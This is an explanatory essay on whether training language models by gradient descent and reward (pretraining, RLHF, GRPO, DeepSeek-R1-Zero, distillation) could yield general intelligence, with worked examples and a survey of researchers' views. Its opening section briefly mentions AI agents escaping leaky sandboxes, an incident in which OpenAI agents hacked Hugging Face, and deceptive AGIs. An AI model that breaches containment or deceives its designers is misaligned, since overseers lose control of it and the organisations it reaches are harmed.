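# Reward functions and parameter optimisation in machine learning, and whether they can lead to general intelligence

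## The argument and the ideas it uses

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting numbers inside itself, unlike older programs, which followed rules written by a programmer. The large language models (LLMs) behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of these numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with random values and changes them gradually until the network's outputs score well. At first the score measures how well the network predicts existing text. In later stages, a growing part of the score is a reward, a number that rises when the system succeeds at a task such as solving a problem or repairing software.

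How far this method can go is a matter of dispute, even among the people who invented it. Some of them think that general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn and perform the full range of mental tasks that people can, needs parts that such training does not supply. Some critics go on to conclude that losing control of AI is not a near-term concern. The argument has no single author, but its steps are these:

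1. Developers build present AI systems by optimising parameters against a score or a reward.
2. General intelligence needs components that this optimisation does not supply.
3. So general intelligence is far off, and problems of control are not near.

VentureBeat's *Why AI can't solve unknown problems* gives the usual description of training, which hardly anyone disputes. The model tunes millions of parameters to turn inputs into outputs, while engineers choose the layers, the learning rate and the formula that scores errors.

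Richard Sutton is the best-known advocate of the view that current systems lack components needed for general intelligence. He is a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to obtain more reward) and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimated that the fluent use of language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He objected that a language model's weights never change while people use it. He and his co-founder Khurram Javed also said that no current system forms its own abstractions, uses them to learn a model of the world and then plans with that model.

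*The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) states the conclusion about control most clearly. Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist at the French engineering school ISEP, argues that neural networks are poor candidates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He concludes that the danger of the present race between AI developers comes from the limits of current models, how people use them and weak regulation, rather than from AGI.

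The control problem is how to ensure that a capable AI system does what its operators intend, and that they can correct or stop it when it does not. Failures range from an agent deleting the wrong files to a system that nobody can switch off. General intelligence is not mentioned in this definition or these examples, so anyone who links it to the control problem needs to give an argument for the link.

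Some people hold one of these claims without the next. *Reward Is Not Enough*, a forum essay, disputes on neuroscientific grounds that reward alone is enough, because several brain regions appear to have training signals that differ from the main reward. The essay still treats control as a concern. Its section on deceptive AGIs opens with a machine that is trying to invent a better solar panel and that its designer believes to be well-motivated.

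Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, doubts that language models lead to human-level intelligence and is also unworried about losing control of them. However, the reason he gave in October 2026 for being unworried differs from the argument's. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports his view that in recent incidents where AI agents went where they should not have, the agents did what people had asked of them, and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". This is a claim about engineering, and whether it is right does not depend on how soon general intelligence arrives.

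Sublime's further reason is that a network's input and output layers are fixed, which would make it "absolutely impossible" for an AI to connect to systems it was not supposed to reach. This argument has not held up, because a network that outputs only text can write commands for a computer to run. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, which was one of the incidents Forlini raised with LeCun.

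### How training changes a parameter

One parameter is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and for a certain input it predicts 2w. The right answer for that input is 6. Training needs a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the output is, and a common choice is the square of the error:

L(w) = (2w − 6)²

With w = 1 the model predicts 2, misses by 4 and has a loss of 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss at that point: how fast the loss changes as w grows. Calculus gives it as 4(2w − 6), which here is −16. The minus sign means that a larger w would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by an amount equal to the slope times a small number, the step size or learning rate. With a step size of 0.1:

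w = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6

The model now predicts 5.2, and the loss has dropped to 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.026, and later steps approach w = 3, where the prediction is exact. If the step size were 0.25, w would instead alternate between 1 and 5 forever, and the loss would stay at 16.

In a large network, training does this to all the parameters at once, with the loss averaged over many examples. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters. The backpropagation algorithm makes this practical by working backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, to find the slope for every parameter in one sweep. In the first stage of a language model's training, the right answer is the next token (a word or part of a word) in an existing text, and the loss is high when the model gave that token a low probability.

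Sublime finds several faults in the procedure. It can settle in a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible. It cannot accommodate hard rules or the structured data of symbolic AI, the older tradition that worked with explicit facts and logic. The loss must also have a derivative, because the procedure follows its slope. Local minima are a serious problem only if they are much worse than the lowest point, which Sublime does not show for large networks. His objection about derivatives is more fundamental, because much of what people want from a machine has no formula for the right answer. He asks how anyone could write, and then differentiate, a score for a game move or a reply in conversation when the best one is unknown.

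### Reward, policy and rollout

One answer to that question is reinforcement learning, which scores the network's attempts at a task, so nobody has to supply the correct action. Here the network is a policy, a rule that chooses what to do in each situation, usually by giving every possible action a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as a full game or a whole solution to a mathematics problem. A reward function gives each rollout a number, higher for better outcomes.

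A policy with two possible answers, A and B, shows how learning can still happen. One parameter, θ, sets the probability of A at 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so at θ = 0 the policy picks each answer half the time. If a rollout produces A and the reward is 1, a standard method called the policy gradient raises θ by the step size times the reward times the slope of the logarithm of A's probability. That slope is 0.5 here, so a step size of 0.1 raises θ to 0.05 and the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.512. If the rollout had produced B, with a reward of 0, this simplest version of the method would have left θ unchanged, even though A was the better answer.

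That calculation uses only the derivative of the policy's probability. The reward can come from a referee, a stopwatch or a program that prints "pass" or "fail", so Sublime's requirement does not apply in the way he supposes. However, a loss measured against a known answer gives the direction in which to adjust each weight after every example, whereas a reward may be a single number for an attempt of several thousand steps, with no indication of which steps contributed to it.

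Training on a reward gives a system the chance to go beyond human examples. A loss computed against human answers pulls a system towards those answers, whereas a reward can favour an answer that nobody wrote down. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then used reinforcement learning to generate a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

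Sutton goes further and treats reward as what makes an action right. In a 2025 interview (Patel, *Richard Sutton*), he said that in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward", and that a model which only predicts text has no goal, because its predictions do not change the world. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a language model which had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be computed, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience. He thereby concedes that such a model can have a goal once training supplies one, and the remaining dispute is over how many parts of life resemble mathematics.

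Rewards also differ in where they come from. The reward for a language model may come from a model of people's preferences (RLHF) or from a program that checks the answer (RLVR). Silver and Sutton make a different distinction, between a person's judgement of an action before anyone has seen its results and a "grounded" reward, which measures the results. If someone eats a cake and reports how it tasted, that is a grounded reward, but an expert's rating of the recipe on paper is not. They think relying on the expert's opinion limits the learner, because it cannot discover a recipe that the expert undervalues.

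Sources disagree about whether grounded rewards exist for the things that matter. *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, a forum essay about AI safety, accepts that reinforcement learning works where the reward is clear and the plans are short. It denies that the method could run a whole mind, whose plans may span years and for which reward signals are "virtually impossible to find". Silver and Sutton think such signals are plentiful, and list exam results, energy consumption, profit, heart rate and some two dozen others. They propose a neural network that picks and combines signals to suit the user's goal. A request to get fitter might become a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps, which the user's feedback then corrects. They present this as a sketch, and having many measurable quantities does not ensure that a combination of them will capture what the user wanted.

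Reward and parameter optimisation are different things, so an objection to one is not automatically an objection to the other. The argument's opening step makes them easy to confuse. The early training of a language model optimises parameters without a reward in the sense used here. Learning from reward can also happen without changing parameters, since Silver and Sutton define a reinforcement-learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error "by any means", including adapting to feedback within a session while the weights stay fixed.

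### What counts as general intelligence

The word "missing" needs a standard, and at least three are in use.

Companies mostly use "AGI" to mean AI that can do a wide range of human work. R&D World, a trade magazine, describes it as AI that can match or exceed human performance across virtually any intellectual task. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", and he defined AGI as covering almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer. By that definition, AGI doesn't require robotic skill, and it requires learning after release only if some jobs can't be done without it. The R&D World article also includes a far looser standard from Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. He considers AGI already achieved if it means an agent that can create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he gives 100,000 such agents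 no chance of building Nvidia.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a more abstract standard in 2007, success across many environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the policy and μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count more. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, but it shows what a system must do to meet the standard. The definition includes reward, so anyone who adopts it would find it hard to argue that reward is foreign to intelligence. A system could still lack the ability to explore and adapt in environments unlike those it trained on.

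François Chollet, an AI researcher who devised a well-known set of puzzles for testing machines (ARC), measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, became stronger than any human player, but by Sublime's count it took 196 million training games. At two hours a game, that is roughly 44,750 years of human play. By Chollet's measure, the program is highly skilled but learned very inefficiently, and a machine that did every job in the economy could still rate poorly if it had needed as much practice for each one. OpenNARS's *State of AI at the dawn of 2021*, from an open-source project on machine reasoning, used a similar standard when it described quick and reliable learning at run time as the challenge AI had not yet met.

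Sublime's definition of AGI is more demanding than any of these. He describes a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, only faster and better, and he expects it to have adaptability, creativity, common sense and long-term memory as well. Defining AGI this way makes it more distant, but does not change how much damage a system that falls short of the definition could do.

### Who rejects what

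The technical disagreements between those who call present methods sufficient and those who call them insufficient are more useful for choosing between them than their commercial interests, because both sides tend to have one. Most of the first group sell systems built with these methods, and most of the second are building alternatives.

David Silver, who played a central role in DeepMind's AlphaGo, and Sutton want to keep training by reward but reject the reliance on human data. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company is valued at $5 billion and wants to reach superintelligence with the methods that worked in games. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, would also change gradient descent. He told Sequoia Capital that gradients are a slow way to form new concepts, and he wants to keep adding random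 units to the network and use training to test which are useful. Silver and Sutton's joint paper counts recent language-model reasoning among the early signs of learning from experience, but a few months later Sutton told Patel that language models start "in the wrong place".

LeCun's objection is nearly the reverse. He keeps gradient descent, which trains the networks he proposes, and gives reward a small part; in a 2016 lecture he compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. He wants a world model, a network that learns from cameras and other sensors to predict the effects of actions. Language models are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", he said in remarks reported in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. By June 2026 he sounded milder. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup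 Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he allowed that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". The difference matters to anyone worried about control, because a slow path could still lead to human-level intelligence.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wants systems that combine neural networks with symbolic machinery and have separate parts for separate jobs. His favourite example in R&D World is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. AlphaFold 3 is itself a neural network whose weights came from gradient descent, so he objects less to optimising parameters than to expecting one general network to do everything. Sutton has publicly praised Marcus for his criticism of language models, but they propose conflicting remedies, since Sutton's most famous essay, *The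 Bitter Lesson*, warns researchers against building human knowledge into their systems. Chollet favours program search, in which a system given a new task looks for a short program that reproduces the examples, using a neural network to guide the search.

Many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, expect the present path to suffice, or at least to go a long way, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Patel put their case to Sutton, arguing that a model trained on human text gets some answers right from the start, which gives reward correct answers to reinforce, and that learning from experience can then build on that base. Sutton conceded that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. Brockman expects AGI "within the next couple years",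 and expects it to be uneven, still failing at some tasks that people find easy.

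## How today's leading models are trained

The argument opens with a claim about how developers build AI systems. The best evidence on this claim is the technical reports that some developers publish with their models. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu AI (which makes GLM) release their models' weights with long accounts of how they were trained. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, also releases the training data and code for its Olmo models.

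These accounts describe much the same sequence. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining, "midtraining" on a smaller and better selection of text, practice with long documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describe similar stages, plus a final one that copies the skills of several trained models into one. Moonshot trained the model in *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens and then with rewards in real and simulated environments. It trained the model in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) the same way, but with images and text together. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and reinforcement learning is again a prominent part of the training after pretraining.

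The American companies with the strongest models disclose much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 confirmed that the model was trained to predict the next token and then with RLHF. It gave no parameter count and no details of the data, hardware, computing power or training method, citing competition and safety. When OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, it said only that it had used "the same reinforcement learning methods behind OpenAI o1", on tasks that needed a browser and Python. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, which quotes the statement, infers that OpenAI rewarded individual skills, and that the long searches come from prompting and from letting the model run for longer. Outsiders cannot check this, because the statement gives neither the reward nor the amount of training. Energy use after pretraining is also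 poorly documented. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) knew of no earlier work that broke it down by stage.

So for the closed models, the claim rests partly on inference. DeepSeek estimates that its V4-Pro model trails the best closed models by about three to six months on standard reasoning tests. If a published training method gets that close, the closed laboratories probably don't depend on a radically different one, although they could have additions that nobody outside knows about. The comparison is also imperfect because open developers get some help from closed models. Zhipu, for example, chose training problems for GLM-5 partly by whether stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve them.

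### Pretraining

The loss in pretraining is the cross-entropy of the model's next-token predictions, averaged over the T tokens of a text:

L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1); θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token based on the ones before it. A correct token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum. At 0.25 it adds 1.39, and at 0.01 it adds 4.61, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The loss never reaches zero on real text, because nobody could predict every word of a novel.

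DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process each token. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. For most of the run, each parameter update averaged the loss over as many as 94.4 million tokens. Dividing the total number of tokens by this batch size gives about 350,000 updates, or somewhat more, since the early batches were smaller.

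DeepSeek's engineers had to intervene to keep gradient descent stable. The loss sometimes jumped suddenly, and returning to an earlier copy of the weights didn't stop it from jumping again. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the layers that send each token to different parts of the network. They capped those values (one component had to stay between −10 and 10) and used slightly older weights to decide where each token should go. Both fixes worked, though the engineers write that they don't fully understand why. People also chose the layers, the mixture of training texts and the step size, which gradient descent doesn't set.

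The result is a base model, which has not yet received any reward but is already capable. With four worked examples in the prompt, the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 64.5 percent of the competition problems in the MATH dataset.

### Learning from examples and preferences

A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to answer instead, using sample conversations and solutions from people or other models. The loss is again cross-entropy, usually counted only over the tokens of the answer. Choosing which tokens count gives developers some control over what the model copies. When a sample coding session in Zhipu's data contained an error and its repair, the developers kept the error in the text but excluded it from the loss, so that the model could learn to repair such mistakes without learning to make them.

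For many requests there is no single right answer to copy, but people can still tell which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns such comparisons into a reward. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number r, so that the numbers predict the choices people made:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A's number is higher by 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 percent of the time. The language model then trains to make this quantity as high as possible on average, where x is the request and y is the answer:

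r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

The policy π is the language model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The second term penalises drifting away from that copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, training should multiply the odds of the first over the second by about 20. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only a limited range of answers, and its scores become unreliable when the language model produces something very different.

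OpenAI showed the value of this stage with InstructGPT in 2022. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Models can also be trained on preference data without reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the same kind of comparisons with an ordinary loss and needs no separate reward model or new rollouts.

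DeepSeek has also dropped the reward model that outputs a single number. For tasks that a program can't check, its V4 models judge answers against written criteria. The same network writes and judges the answers, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both at once. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a little human annotation, but because both roles share the same weights, the model may well make the same mistakes in each. Zhipu combines fixed rules, reward models and language-model judges, because each has a weakness. Rules cover only what someone can state exactly, reward models are easier to exploit, and the judges' scores vary more.

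### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the human judge. JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, therefore chose RLVR over RLHF for its Mellum 2 model. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could check the answer to every training problem, so the company did not have to train a reward model whose errors might outweigh the useful signal.

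Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is now common in open models. DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Mellum 2 all use versions of it. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer i gets a score for how much better it did than the others:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Developers call A_i the advantage. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 to the two correct ones and 0 to the other six. The calculation has four steps:

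1. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
2. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
3. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73.
4. Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

The update then raises the log-probability of the tokens in the two correct answers, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers it for the tokens in the six wrong answers, with a weight of 0.58. GRPO therefore uses failures too, whereas the simplest policy gradient makes no update from an attempt that earned 0. It also gives more weight to rare successes. If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, but if seven are right, each has an advantage of 0.38.

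Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so any mistakes made on the way to a correct answer are reinforced too. The method relies on averaging over many rollouts to correct for this. A limit on each update also keeps an unrepresentative group of answers from changing the model too much. In *GLM-5*, training stops raising the probability of a token in a correct answer once it has risen by 28 percent, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a wrong answer once it has fallen by 20 percent. Zhipu removed this stage's penalty for drifting away from the starting model, to speed up improvement.

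If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average, a group of eight answers has about an 8 percent chance of containing a correct one, and a group of 32, the size Zhipu used, has about a 27 percent chance. Developers therefore put a lot of effort into finding problems of the right difficulty. Zhipu kept problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve, and the Allen Institute discarded problems that its model already solved too often.

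Reinforcement learning for agents works the same way, but on whole sessions instead of single answers. Zhipu built more than 10,000 software tasks with automatic checks, and DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of isolated test computers at once to train its models. Zhipu calculates the loss only on the tokens that the model wrote, not on what the computer returned. This stage therefore rewards actions that lead to success but does not directly train the model to predict their effects.

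### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Most models go through so many training stages that it is hard to know what reward contributed. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports an experiment that removed some of the other stages. DeepSeek took its base model, DeepSeek-V3, skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to GRPO. The prompt told the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer, each between markers. Fixed rules rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned, and nobody showed it sample solutions at this stage.

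The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training, well above the average human competitor's. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its reasoning.

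The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese, and it was poor at writing and at following instructions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in alternation. The scores at each step show what each kind of training changed (all are percentages):

| Version | Training at this step | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | User preference (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
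|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the mathematics score by 15 points and hardly changed how well the model followed instructions. The last stage, which added a reward for what users prefer, improved instruction following but hardly changed the mathematics score. Each reward mostly improved what it measured. Making the model pleasant to use may also have lowered its performance on some tasks, since R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 against 78.8 percent)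 and on graduate-level science questions (75.8 against 71.5 percent).

Guo and colleagues call this "pure reinforcement learning", but that describes only the training after pretraining. The base model had already been trained on a vast amount of human mathematics, and they conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for reasoning, which can be unlocked with hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. An experiment called OctoThinker supports this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the same GRPO recipe that greatly improved Alibaba's Qwen model failed entirely on Meta's Llama. The guide's explanation is that Qwen's midtraining included a lot of text with step-by-step reasoning, so Qwen, unlike Llama, already corrected itself some of the time, and the reward could reinforce this. Many developers now use midtraining to prepare a model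 for reinforcement learning, typically with 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected mathematics, science and code. It takes other experiments to determine whether the reward then adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

### Merging models, and where the computing power goes

Training one model for several rewards in turn can damage what it learned earlier. DeepSeek avoids this by training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model to imitate more than ten of them. This is distillation, and in *DeepSeek-V4* it completely replaces an earlier stage that mixed many rewards in one run. The single model writes its own answers, and the loss measures how far its probabilities are from those of the specialists:

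L(θ) = Σ w_i × D(π, π_i)

Here π is the model in training, π_i is the i-th specialist, w_i is the weight the developers give that specialist, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

Zhipu uses a related formula, which scores each token by the natural logarithm of the specialist's probability divided by the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the score is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.1, the score is −1.10 and the token becomes less likely. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas a checking program gives one number for a whole answer. The last large training stage in two leading open models therefore uses no reward from the outside world, although the specialists got their skills from rewards.

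Reward training also uses much less computing power than the rest of training, at least in the one case with full public figures. Morrison and colleagues found that the base of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, including a first round of fine-tuning, took about 1.12 million hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. The preference tuning and RLVR that turned it into a reasoning model took about 97,000, or 8 percent of the total. When they included every experiment and failed run for the whole Olmo 3 family, reinforcement learning accounted for 17 percent. RLVR was worthwhile, adding 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and 5 to 6 points on difficult reasoning compared with the models after preference tuning. These are small models by the standards of 2026, and the largest companies may use a very different share.

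Even within reward training, most of the work is producing rollouts, the attempts the model learns from, rather than optimising its weights. The model produces them in the same way it answers users' questions. In the reasoning model's own part of the training, rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and producing them took 87 percent of the energy. Separate processors calculated the changes to the weights, and were idle about three quarters of the time while waiting for more rollouts.

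### Why developers rely on gradients and rewards

The main reason for using gradients is to save computation. One way to measure a parameter's effect on the loss is to change it slightly, run the network again and compare the results. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a single update would take 70 billion runs, or about 22 years at a hundredth of a second per run. Backpropagation calculates all 70 billion slopes with about as much computation as three runs. It can do so because the parameters in a layer affect the loss only through the layers after it. Once the algorithm has calculated how the loss depends on a layer's output, it can reuse that result for every parameter in the layer and for the layers before it.

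Reward is useful when there are no examples to fine-tune on. For example, a test can check whether a new version of a program runs twice as fast as the old one, even if no programmer knows how to write such a version.

Both tools also keep improving with more computing power. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, which disappointed researchers who had hoped to copy how people understand the game. Sutton named two general methods that scale with computation, search and learning. He did not single out gradient descent or language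 models, so the essay supports scalable methods in general, and a better one could replace those in use now.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that older software let people automate what they could specify, while neural networks let them automate what they can verify. For a model to practise a task, he says, it must be able to start again after a failed attempt, make a great many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. A coding problem with tests meets all three conditions, but negotiating a peace treaty meets none.

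Developers' current priorities fit Karpathy's account. DeepSeek used no new training algorithms after pretraining its September 2026 model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes "essentially all" of the gains from that stage to tasks and environments that were more numerous, more varied and easier to check, and calls the optimisation procedure "unremarkable". This is DeepSeek's own assessment, but a company has little reason to play down its inventions. The reliance on these tasks also suggests that human knowledge now enters training in another way, because someone has to design the programs that generate them and decide what counts as success.

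It is still unclear how far such tasks extend. Interconnects is mildly pessimistic about work in which feedback takes hours or days, such as scientific experiments, because the harder a problem is, the less often a model can attempt it many times in parallel. However, developers already train models on some tasks without a fixed answer by having language models grade the responses against written criteria. Progress on these tasks depends on whether the grades remain accurate when a model is trained hard to raise them.

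### Where the description stops fitting

Pretraining is mathematically closer to reinforcement learning than it sounds, even though it has no reward. A policy gradient that gave a reward of 1 to every token in a human text would change the weights exactly as pretraining's cross-entropy loss does. The difference is that the model learns from text written by people in pretraining and from text it writes itself in reinforcement learning.

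Developers normally release a model with its parameters fixed, but it can still pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, look things up, run programs and try several solutions. When Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Zero answer each AIME question several times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9 to 86.7 percent with the same parameters. In tests of formal mathematics, DeepSeek's V4 models can call tools up to 500 times, including a program that checks each step of a proof. Training makes a model better at using these methods and tools, but a description of the training alone leaves out what they add to its performance.

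Evolution strategies adjust the weights without backpropagation. They make many copies of a network, add small random changes to all the parameters of each copy, score the copies, and move the original towards the changes that scored well. Researchers had long thought this hopeless for very large networks, because they can be changed in so many directions. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters this way, using only about 30 copies at each step, and reported better results than GRPO on a number puzzle. Thirty random changes are too few to find the slope for every parameter, but they were apparently enough to improve a model that already had most of the ability. Those models had all been pretrained with backpropagation, and nobody has trained a leading language model with evolution strategies from the start.

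AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve programs without changing the models' parameters. The models propose changes to a piece of code, another program runs and scores each version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known method since 1969 had needed 49. The system still depends on an automatic score and on language models trained by gradient descent.

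The argument's opening step is therefore correct about where the weights of today's leading models come from, with some uncertainty about the closed ones. It would be wrong to say that those weights come mainly from reward, or that optimising them is all that happens when a system solves a problem. A critic of reward has to account for the abilities of base models that have never received one. An objection to gradient descent applies to nearly every weight in these models. But how a system got its parameters does not settle what it can compute with them, so the critic must still show that a network trained this way cannot do what general intelligence requires.

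## Theory: whether maximising reward could be enough

No one has proved that maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence, or that no system trained on rewards can be generally intelligent. Researchers have proved narrower results about which goals a reward can express and how hard learning can be. They have also debated a bolder claim, that pursuing one simple reward could produce every ability that people associate with intelligence.

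### Which goals a reward can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected value of a sum of rewards. In its usual form the sum is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35 percent as much as the same reward now.

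The hypothesis is about what a reward can express, not how a system would learn to maximise one. It still matters for building AI, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If he was right, and if every goal amounts to a reward, then a method that could maximise any reward would be enough to build AI.

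Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The ranking also covers gambles between histories. They then ask what the ranking must be like for a reward to reproduce it, and find five conditions:

1. Completeness: the goal ranks any two options, or counts them as equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
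3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same experience before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

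The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they are enough to give every history a number, its utility u. A reward then follows at once, because each new experience can earn the amount by which it changes the utility. The drawback is that this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so calculating it could take a perfect memory. The fifth condition removes the need for one. If t is an experience and h is the history that follows it, then

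u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Suppose t has a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.5, and two possible continuations have utilities of 10 and 4. Putting t in front changes the utilities to 7 and 4, which shrinks the gap between them from 6 to 3. Researchers call a reward that depends only on the latest experience a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal has a Markov reward of this kind if and only if it meets all five conditions.

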